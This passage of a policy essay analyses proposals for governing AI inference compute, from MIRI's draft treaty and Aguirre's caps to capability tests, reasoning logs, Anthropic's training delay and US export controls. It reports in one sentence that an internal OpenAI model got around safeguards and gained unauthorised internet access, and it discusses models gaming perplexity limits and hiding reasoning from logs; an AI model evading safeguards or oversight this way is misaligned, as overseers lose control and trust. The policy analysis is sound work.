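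Dispersal hardly matters for a small number of very hard tasks. A thousand tasks like those in the example would need ten H100s for 12 days, drawing about 14 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of chips working for several months, and they acknowledge that smaller uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

Even OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations might not have qualified. If the model used a trillion parameters per token and ran on H100s at 20% of top speed, writing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours would have taken about 4,100 chips. That is thousands of chips, but for less than four days. Reading the input would have required more chips over the same period. A scheme meant to detect such a project would have to measure use over much shorter periods, which makes violations harder to distinguish from measurement error.

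### What inspectors would learn about users

How much private information an inspector needs depends on what the inspector is trying to find out. Telling whether a chip is training or running a model takes very little. Rahman and Tajdari's readings contain no prompts, weights or training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that a model's chip activity will look much the same whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. That protects users' privacy, but it also means that these signals cannot show whether someone is using a model for something dangerous.

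Re-running samples requires real prompts, which may include medical records or government secrets. Companies already store many of these prompts. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs for 30 days by default, though approved customers can opt out, and Google's standard period is 90 days. Verification would let another party read the prompts, possibly one working for a rival government.

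Baker and colleagues suggest several protections. Operators could delete prompts after a few days if nothing looked wrong, or let large customers keep their own records and produce them on request. Inspectors could choose a random sample using only coded fingerprints of the prompts, so the operator would store just that sample. The comparison could run on sealed computers that both sides have checked and that release only a short result, such as pass or fail. They estimate that storing the data would add around 0.01% to the cost of inference, so the obstacles are legal and political rather than financial.

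Many large models send each token to a few of their specialised parts, called experts. To classify a model's work, one of Ansari's mechanisms would log which experts it uses. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from this kind of information, so such logs would need about as much protection as the prompts themselves.

Baker and colleagues would also let people and organisations with small amounts of data declare that they had followed the rules, which would spare most users any inspection. The exemption depends on the amount of data, not the compute spent on it, so it could cover someone who asks only a few dangerous questions and has the model work on each for days.

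## Proposals for limiting or supervising inference

Rules based on training compute, or on the amount of data a user handles, can miss one person's intensive use of a model. Researchers and AI companies have suggested rules based on other criteria, such as chip speed, the model's tested abilities and the customer's identity. Some of these would limit training, some would limit inference, and several would only require people to report what they do.

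| Proposal | Effect on training | Effect on running models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for models prepared for heavy inference | Adds duties, sets no limit | Sets no limit |
| Caps on total compute and on operations per second | Bans the largest runs | Limits speed |
| Supervision of all large clusters | Bans runs above 10^24 FLOP | Brings inspections, but existing models can run |
| Capability tests with large token budgets | None unless a law acts on the results | None unless a law acts on the results |
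| Declared budgets and reasoning logs | None | Creates records, sets no limit |
| Identity checks for heavy users | None | Restricts who can use a lot of compute per task |
| Duties on large companies | Depends on the duties | Depends on the duties |
| Limit on how well a model predicts text | Limits pre-training | None |
| Anthropic's delay of pre-training | Postpones one run | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None directly | Postpones one internal use |

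### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold alongside the one at 10^26 FLOP. It would cover models with, for example, more than 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, but only if post-training had prepared them to use a lot of inference. The rule would still depend on how a model was trained, so a developer could work out in advance whether it applied.

The lower tier would include DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24. Ord's own example is OpenAI's deep research, a tool based on o3 that searches the web and writes reports. He thinks it may outperform a model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP even if it falls below that threshold.

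The tier would not cover most small distilled models or gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with about a ninth of the larger model's compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model at 10^23 FLOP needs about 27 times as much inference as one at 10^24 to reach the same performance. The lower threshold therefore increases the inference needed for evasion but does not prevent it.

The condition about post-training is hard to apply. Most leading models now reason at length, so the condition would exclude few of them, and the tier would work much like a general threshold of 10^24. A developer could also publish a plain model and leave the post-training to others, who need very little compute if they can copy another model's reasoning.

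The number of models covered would grow, but not enormously. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty puts the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025, and the treaty's full text gives 50 to 100 above 10^24. Ord mainly worries that a second tier would add complexity and blur the clear lines that make thresholds useful. He does not try to answer this objection, and offers capability tests as another option.

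### A cap on operations per second

In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes two hard caps. The total computation behind any output of an AI model could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, which was more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. The model also could not run faster than 10^20 operations per second.

Aguirre equates 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, so the speed cap would be about 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s. The B200 figure is probably too low, because by total processing performance a B200 is only about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. At the same precision, the cap would allow about 44,000 B200s. Aguirre may have used the B200's much higher speed on 4-bit numbers. A law would have to specify the number format, or a company could change the speed counted under the law by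 switching formats. The draft treaty deals with this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

Very few uses of inference come near this cap. If OpenAI's agents used a trillion parameters per token on the Navier–Stokes problem, they ran at about 8 × 10^17 operations per second, less than 1% of the cap. Ten H100s working through a thousand hard tasks would run at about 0.01% of it. A speed cap also doesn't limit total computation, since a user can run a slower system for longer.

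The cap on total compute mainly limits training. The Navier–Stokes output took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 0.03% of the 10^27 FLOP cap. If training had used none of the allowance, a system running at the maximum legal speed would have to work on a single output for 116 days to reach the cap.

Aguirre accepts that caps this high would probably not stop AI powerful enough to cause serious disruption. He means them as a backstop against a runaway superintelligence. For less extreme systems he relies on safety licences and on strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was not at fault. Developers could avoid strict liability in several ways, including by staying at or below a tenth of each cap.

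He would also make companies report any model that uses more than 10^25 FLOP in training or runs at more than 10^18 operations per second. This requirement matters more for inference than the cap does. The Navier–Stokes agents ran at just under that speed counting only the computation used to write their output, and reading their input would probably have taken them over the threshold.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* propose counting every computation that could have changed the output, back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. A distilled model's total therefore includes its teacher's training compute, which the European Commission's guidelines leave out. The total for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, distilled from R1, would start at the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1. The drawback is that someone has to trace where the training data came from,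 including any web text written by other models.

The method is less clear for a service with many customers. One customer's answer does not affect another's, so by the strict definition each has its own, much lower speed. But the appendixes also offer the shortcut of using the whole cluster's speed. The shortcut would put the earlier service with 116,000 H100s slightly over the cap, even though no single task used much compute, while the strict definition would put it far below. Lawmakers would need to choose between them.

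Aguirre would enforce the caps through the chips. A chip could be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, and to stop working unless a remote authority kept renewing its licence to do a certain amount of training or inference. The authority would receive readings about the chip's activity but would not see the users' data.

He concedes that the caps would become harder to maintain. Faster chips would bring smaller clusters under the rule, and better algorithms would let people do more within the caps. He cites research showing that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If that rate held for the most capable AI, the authorities would have to lower the caps tenfold every two and a half years to keep the same effect. His plan allows an international agency to lower them.

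### Supervising every large cluster

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by MIRI's researchers, would place large groups of chips under supervision regardless of what they are used for. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, member states would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no private individuals, though a well-funded university laboratory might reach the limit.

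The figure of sixteen H100s is consistent with the treaty's training limits. That many chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a training run needs approval, and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which training is banned.

If inspectors could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. An international technical body could also impose slower links between chips, or limit the chips' arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth, to make training impractical while still allowing inference. Slower links would serve that purpose, but a limit on memory bandwidth could easily hinder inference more than training, because generating long answers usually depends more on bandwidth than training does.

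The treaty therefore restricts training and requires supervision of inference, but it does not limit how long an existing model may work on a task. Developers have published the weights of many large models, and MIRI's researchers consider it infeasible to stop people from using them. Even an exempt cluster of 16 H100s could run the 100-billion-parameter model described earlier on about 140 tasks a day, each with 10,000 times the usual compute.

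The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI's reasoning models are an early sign that training compute may matter less. Part of their answer is to restrict research as well. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, inspectors who began by looking for clusters of 16 H100s would have to look for less than one after three years. The commentary says the restrictions must also cover algorithms for inference. But the article's list names only training methods and chips, so a new way of organising thousands of agents might fall outside it.

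Their other answer is that governments should stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, because after that the controls would have to cover inference and become more invasive. They also say it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous research.

In August 2025 the researchers judged that it was not obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is harder to defend now that Anthropic estimates Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. A treaty signed today would stop large new training runs but leave models this capable in use. By the researchers' reasoning, such a treaty would probably need controls on inference that their draft does not contain.

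MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. In its suggested first stage, the United States and China would jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such a promise would restrict what people do with a model, however much compute they use, but it would be very hard to verify.

### Testing models with a large budget

Regulators could instead test what a model can do with a lot of inference compute and base the rules for it on the result. Ord suggests this, and it is the most direct way to find a small model that becomes dangerous when someone runs it for a long time. Testing alone restrains nobody, so a law has to attach consequences to the results. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei has called for a law that would block "the training or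 deployment" of models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved too.

In a presentation at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Caparelli Piochi gives an example of what an ordinary test can miss. A model below the training threshold scores as safe when a tester runs it alone with a standard amount of compute. A company then connects it to the web and lets it run code. Using far more compute than the tester allowed, the model looks for weak points in a network, tries attacks and reads the latest reports of software flaws.

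The hard part is choosing the reasoning budget for tests. Caparelli Piochi proposes that each provider declare the most reasoning a customer can set for one call to the model, and support the declaration with signed specifications and logs. Testers would then use that amount, which gives them a definite number and gives providers a reason to keep it low.

However, an agent can make hundreds of calls during one task. If the declared maximum is 100,000 tokens per call, an agent that makes 500 calls can use 50 million tokens. A declaration for whole tasks would be more useful, although the provider would have to recognise which calls belong together. When a developer publishes a model's weights, no provider controls the budget, so Caparelli Piochi proposes that the developer disclose the information in the model's documentation.

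A regulator could also base the budget on what an attacker might spend. AISI's price was about $10 for 50 million tokens. At that price, an attempt with 10 billion tokens, the limit on Epoch AI's programming benchmark, would cost about $2,000, and a thousand attempts would cost $2 million. A regulator could afford this for a few models but probably not for every model above 10^24 FLOP. Falling prices would also make any budget set in money out of date within about a year, so someone would have to repeat the tests after release.

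Testing a model at several inference budgets would be better than testing it at only one. If its success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the tester has only a lower bound on what it can do. If the rate has levelled off, the result is more reassuring, at least for the methods the tester tried. The regulator also has to decide whether the model should be told which of its answers are right, because repeated attempts help much more with that feedback.

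### Keeping records of reasoning

Caparelli Piochi's remaining reform is to keep full records of a model's reasoning in high-risk uses and let auditors see them on request. The records would help investigators find out how someone had used a model, but would not prevent that use. Some companies hide the reasoning even from the customers who pay for it, so auditors would need a legal right to see it.

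Caparelli Piochi writes that none of the reforms depends on a research breakthrough. That seems right for declaring budgets and testing models at them. It is more doubtful for the logs, which Caparelli Piochi accepts are useful only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to ensure this. Developers would have to disclose some of what makes the text less trustworthy, such as reasoning that a model does without writing it down.

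The presentation proposes adding the reforms to the EU's Code of Practice as technical annexes. That would be quick, but the Code's safety measures apply only to models in the systemic-risk class. They would not cover DeepSeek-R1, the presentation's main example of a model that gets around the threshold, unless the Commission designated it as systemic-risk. A budget declaration could go into the basic documentation that providers of smaller general-purpose models also have to keep, and the Commission could use it to choose which models to test.

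These reforms do not cover distillation either. Caparelli Piochi would deal with that separately, by making developers disclose which models they learned from.

### Identity checks for heavy users

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, as banks have to do with their customers. Ansari argues that the idea also applies to inference, since many of the same companies sell compute for both training and inference. A provider could let most people use a model as they do now and ask for identification only when a single task used a very large amount of compute.

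Such a check would restrict who can run a model, but not what an approved customer does with it. It suits the case that training thresholds handle worst, in which one person uses a great deal of compute on a few questions. It could also deter people who want to stay anonymous, even if the provider never reads their prompts.

The level would be difficult to set. At AISI's price, 100 million tokens cost about $20 and a billion cost about $200. A check at 100 million tokens would affect many programmers who leave an agent running overnight, while one at a billion would miss attackers who succeed with fewer tokens, as AISI's results suggest some would.

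Customers could also divide a task between several accounts or companies. Splitting would do little harm to results on exam questions and mathematics problems. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, short runs on these did about as well on average as one long run, or better. Splitting would do more harm on a long programming job, where each step depends on earlier ones.

Ansari notes that checking users is harder than checking companies that train models. A training customer is usually large, easy to identify and committed to a long job, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by software. The checks also miss anyone who runs a published model on their own chips. Ansari concludes from the wider literature that control through cloud companies is necessary but insufficient.

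### Duties on companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. A regulator would then not need to attribute each FLOP to a particular model. The same duties could cover a company's use of thousands of agents for research and its use of one model to write synthetic data for training another.

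Ord thinks inference scaling strengthens the case for this approach, because companies may improve their models internally without outsiders noticing. He also recommends that companies disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future. A duty on the company could require these disclosures before it released anything.

Whether the approach would limit training or running models depends on the duties it imposes. A duty to disclose would limit neither, while a duty to get approval for risky internal uses could limit both. California's law already takes a company's revenue into account, but it applies only to companies that train a model above the threshold.

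A trigger based on spending would catch large operations but miss small ones. The earlier service with 116,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion a year, more than almost any plausible limit. Running ten H100s for 12 days, enough for a thousand very hard tasks, would cost less than $9,000. A rule about large companies helps against someone using a published model at that scale only if it stops the dangerous model from being published.

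### OpenAI's limit on predicting text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The limits would change over time, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

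Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. It comes from the loss, the same measure of error that the scaling laws use:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in six has a perplexity of 6, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that ten times the training compute lowers the loss by about 11%. A model with a loss of 2.0 would improve to about 1.78, and its perplexity would fall from 7.4 to 5.9.

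A perplexity limit has an advantage over a FLOP limit if a developer finds a more efficient way to train. The model then reaches the perplexity limit with less compute, whereas a FLOP limit would let it become more capable. Developers can also measure perplexity easily during training.

Perplexity is usually measured with one forward pass per token, so the result stays the same however long the model later reasons about a problem. A perplexity limit therefore restricts pre-training but not inference, and a company at the limit could still use 10,000 agents on one proof.

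Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to work on it with others, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also said that companies could easily game the measure and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

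The objection about reinforcement learning is especially important for inference. A company that could not improve its model's predictions would have good reason to train it on successful attempts at tasks instead, and generating those attempts is mostly inference. The company could also give the finished model more compute per task. A limit meant to slow progress might therefore shift progress to these two activities, which perplexity measures worst.

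Gaming looks easier to reduce, though not to eliminate. For example, perplexity per token depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. If one model uses tokens twice as long as another's and predicts the whole text equally well, its loss per token is twice as high, so a perplexity of 6 becomes 36. Companies could avoid this by measuring the loss per character on an agreed set of texts. It would be harder to detect a model that its developer had deliberately made slightly worse at predicting ordinary text but no worse at useful work.

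### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

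Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length.

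The delay restrains only one kind of training, so smaller-scale research and the running of existing models continue. By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's research agents alone could use almost as much compute in those six weeks as a training run at the EU's threshold. The estimate of two to three days comes from a model and could be well off, but the effect could plausibly be much shorter than the delay itself because so much other work continues.

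Anthropic's other measure does restrict how a trained model is run. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

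Unlike a compute cap, the wait applies only to using the new model for capabilities research. The company can still sell the model or use it for safety research, and can continue capabilities research with the previous model. Someone has to decide which research counts as capabilities research, and this is often unclear. For example, a better way to train a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful. The starting date could also cause disputes, because a model already runs a great deal during reinforcement learning, before training is complete.

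Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improvement might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add at most 12 weeks in total.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, which would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's "Pacing 2.0"*, cites a Reuters report that the proposed legal minimum is 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, that would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in either case, because the previous model would keep working during each wait, and the better that model is, the less delay the wait would add.

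## What wider controls would cost ordinary users

A 14-day wait before one company uses a new model for research does not affect a hospital. But a limit on chips or total compute could, because the hospital's software may run on the same machines as a bank's fraud checks and a frontier developer's experiments. How much ordinary users would lose depends partly on how much of the world's AI compute they use now.

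### Who uses the compute

Estimates for the whole industry differ. Deloitte puts inference at about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that inference will overtake training only by 2030. The International Energy Agency, quoted in *The IEA Weighs in*, agrees with Deloitte, at least for energy use. Some of the difference may come from definitions. Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is inference done for training, and an analyst could count it as either.

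Figures for single companies are more informative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development (R&D), after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. For three other companies, Epoch AI collected what they spent:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | R&D share |
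|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The Anthropic figures come from press reports, while the two Chinese companies published theirs when they listed on the stock market. Both Chinese companies had little revenue at the time, so the proportion going to users has probably grown since.

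R&D is also much broader than training a model for release. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models accounted for only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. If the share was the same in 2025, the runs that thresholds and treaties target took about 5% of OpenAI's compute.

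A limit on all AI chips would affect many organisations that are not involved in frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Smaller developers, people running open models, recommender systems, and models for video, biology and robotics probably used most of the rest.

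### Why they share the same chips

Deloitte expects most AI computation in 2026 to stay on expensive, top-end chips, mainly in large data centres, even as cheaper chips designed for inference sell well. When a hospital asks a cloud service to summarise a patient's record, the server can process that request together with requests from other customers. If one of those comes from a research agent using the same model, the chip processes both at the same time, using the same kind of multiplication. Only the provider's account records show who sent each request.

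Whole data centres change purpose too. xAI had used its Colossus 1 site in Memphis for its own models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic. A developer that controls its chips can also move them from serving customers to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that developers may lack this freedom where a cloud partner runs their models for them. A licence to serve hospitals would therefore be weak evidence of how the chips were being used three months later, unless someone kept checking.

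### What 758 H100s can do

The US remote-access rule requires a licence above 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. On the assumptions behind the earlier cost of a task (a 100-billion-parameter model on chips running at 20% of 10^15 operations per second), one H100 produces one 1,000-token answer per second. In a day, 758 of them produce

758 × 86,400 ≈ 65 million answers

or about 6,500 answers that each use 10,000 times the usual compute. Other workloads need very different numbers of chips:

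| Daily workload | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| A bank with 50,000 staff, 100 ordinary answers each | 58 |
| 1,000 hard tasks, each at 10,000 times the usual compute | 116 |
| 700 million people, 10 ordinary answers each | 81,000 |

The last row is roughly the number of people in China who use generative AI. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites an official estimate that more than 700 million had used it by the end of June.

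A limit on total compute would restrict ordinary users before it stopped people from running hard tasks. A limit loose enough to allow the national chatbot would also let someone use the same 81,000 chips for 700,000 hard tasks a day. A limit tight enough to prevent 1,000 hard tasks a day would leave room for fewer than 10 million ordinary answers a day, or fewer than ten each for a million people.

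A limit on compute per task separates these uses much better. If the limit were 1,000 times the compute for an ordinary answer, or 2 × 10^17 FLOP, a model could still read a 200,000-token patient record, which takes about a fifth of the limit by the simple formula. The limit would affect the bank mainly when its security team wanted an agent to search the bank's own software for flaws, since defenders need long runs for the same reason attackers do.

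A limit set in TPP also loosens as software and memory improve. A given amount of computing power could on average run about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the past year as at the start, based on the growth rates in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### The case for denying inference compute

David Feith, a former official on Donald Trump's National Security Council, sees no reason to treat running a model as harmless compared with training it. Writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, he argues that training larger models, running more experiments and deploying more powerful systems all require large amounts of advanced compute, and that the United States and its allies have a big lead in it.

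In the economic argument, agents count as workers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 15%, with little change expected through 2027. At that share, China could run 5 to 26 million of those agents. If an agent does anything like the work of an office employee, the country with more chips gets a larger workforce and more money for its armed forces.

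Morrison Foerster describes the aim of US controls since 2022 as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute needed to "develop and deploy" frontier models for military and civilian purposes. One reason to care about deployment is that success in AISI's cyber tests kept rising with the number of tokens used. But a few attacks need few chips, so denying compute in bulk would hinder a campaign against thousands of targets more than a single well-chosen break-in.

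The argument from AI research seems to me the strongest. If final training runs take only a tenth of R&D compute, a limit on those runs doesn't restrict the other nine-tenths, and agents now do more of that work. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at public prices, had been doubling about every month. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has a limited time to use its compute lead before models can build their successors without human help. Anyone who also wants American companies to slow down, as Amodei does, needs China to slow down at the same time.

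However, this is an argument for denying compute to researchers, not hospitals. Hospitals would lose theirs only because nobody has a reliable way to supply them without also supplying researchers.

### The case against

The lost growth behind the economic argument for controls is also a cost, because those millions of agents would have done a good deal of work that nobody wants to prevent. The US government has acknowledged such benefits. In a 2024 rule on data centres, BIS called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology" that could improve access to health care, education and food, for example through virtual lessons in places short of teachers.

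How much of that a control would prevent depends on whether it makes compute expensive or unobtainable. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without controls. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, a 60% increase would raise the cost of an ordinary answer from about 0.08 cents to 0.13 cents, which a hospital would hardly notice. The annual bill for the earlier service with 116,000 H100s would rise from about $3 billion to nearly $5 billion. A shortage is worse for small users, because a provider that cannot buy more chips has to turn some customers away or make them wait.

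Open models are only a partial remedy. Ord points out that free weights become less attractive when users must pay for a lot of inference to get good results. A clinic, for example, can download a model for free but still needs access to enough chips to run it.

Some of the burden falls on countries that are not the target. The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and Nanos and colleagues report that Dell and Supermicro have therefore told customers in South-East Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. A Malaysian hospital group with no Chinese customers could be among those waiting. It could rent from an American-owned data centre instead, but it would then depend on a foreign company for computing power it had meant to own. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it said that the United States was committed to promoting global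 adoption of its technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". How quickly BIS grants licences will determine whether that holds for the hospital group.

Rhodium Group reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and his allies argue that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Nvidia would earn a lot from that dependence, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, agrees that controls have encouraged self-reliance and a rival set of technologies. But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 when Washington was willing to allow its sale, which suggests Beijing wants its own chips whatever the United States does.

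Wider controls also raise objections about fairness. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 17 November that it firmly opposed the remote-access rule, which it said interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, calling for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Friendly governments have objected too. When the AI Diffusion Rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members under quotas, two senior members of the European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

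The nuclear treaty that Shavit took as a model recognises its signatories' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. China and Malaysia never agreed to the American export rules, so the United States owes them nothing similar in return. A treaty that limited inference would have to offer its members more than the export rules do, or many of them would have little reason to join.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

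Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would change the gap between the AI compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese companies. In one scenario, Trump makes deals with China, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200s.

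| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | US lead in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the US lead in 2027, which Rhodium Group would otherwise put at 6 times. The effect on the lead in 2030 depends on why Chinese production grows. If production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict enforcement preserves a larger lead, at 17 times instead of 5 if production is weak, or 5 instead of 3 if it is strong. If Huang is right that enforcement itself causes the growth, the lead is 5 times under either policy, because strict enforcement leads to strong production and deals lead to weak production. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a larger lead for only a few years.

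Most of the evidence so far points to weak production, at least through 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that even under very aggressive assumptions, Huawei would make only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says Huawei plans no chip to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Both organisations favour controls, but Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst who spoke to Tao, also names the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, as a remaining bottleneck. This evidence is of little use for predicting production in 2030.

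China has about four times as many people as the United States, so a 12-fold American lead in total compute would be nearly 50-fold per person. The per-person figure exaggerates the difference in service to ordinary users, because American data centres also serve customers in much of the rest of the world.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, because it expects fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of White House advisers to keep the administration from committing to either.

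### Whether Chinese chips can serve ordinary demand

The analysts in Tao's article, which appeared in the state-run Global Times, are fairly relaxed about everyday AI. Xiang concedes that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", given the cost of large training clusters. But he thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute says that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, can already handle many inference tasks. Ma Jihua, also a telecoms analyst, says that companies that had planned to use H200s for inference must now change their plans, which may speed up the switch to domestic chips.

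A state newspaper has an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the arithmetic mostly supports its claim about chatbots. CFR's aggressive assumption is that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026. Giving 700 million people ten answers a day each takes about 81,000 H100s, and two million Huawei chips would be enough even if each did only a twentieth of an H100's work.

Serving agents would be harder. If 1% of those people each gave an agent one task a day at 10,000 times the usual compute, the country would need about 810,000 H100s. Each Huawei chip would then have to do two-fifths of the work of an H100, and no compute would be left for training. If Huawei made half as many chips, each would have to do four-fifths of the work of an H100.

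If the analysts are right, American controls that cover every use would mainly hold back frontier training, while ordinary services would keep running on domestic chips. That is close to what a training-only control is meant to do, though much cruder. The result would also disappoint supporters of denial, because chips that can answer 700 million people's questions can also run research agents.

### Exempting small users

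Under the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders, a buyer could have split its yearly allowance of about 1,700 H100s across any number of shipments, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That many chips could produce 147 million ordinary answers a day, enough for almost any hospital or bank in the world.

Some very ambitious research would also have been possible under the exemption. By the earlier estimate, writing the text for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have taken 88 hours on 4,100 H100s. Anyone with a model that good could have done it in about nine days with the 1,700 the exemption allowed. The exemption renewed every January, so a buyer could have had 3,400 chips by the second year.

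A much smaller exemption would restrict ordinary users little. The 2025 draft treaty exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. A cluster of that size can produce 1.4 million ordinary answers a day, more than most hospitals could use, but would need about two and a half years to write the text for the proof. However, a model with 3 trillion parameters would not fit in its memory, so a hospital would have to use a smaller model or rent computing capacity.

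### Giving each country an allowance

Under a national allowance, each country's government or market determines who gets the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule gave most countries the same allowance, about 50,000 H100s over three years, regardless of population. Used only for ordinary answers, those chips could have produced about 4.3 billion a day, which is about 700 for each resident of Singapore and three for each resident of India.

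An allowance in proportion to population would fix that problem, but not the problem of how chips are distributed within each country. A ministry could give all 50,000 chips to a single research project and leave hospitals with none, or the richest companies could buy them first.

The American rule also exempted some companies from the country quota. BIS explained that chips sent to companies with its highest level of approval would not count against the quota, nor would chips sent to companies approved for that particular country, which had separate quotas. The country quota would therefore have restricted local firms more than the large American cloud companies. Ordinary people could have kept using chatbots, provided the chatbots ran on machines owned by approved companies.

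### Licensing very high compute per task

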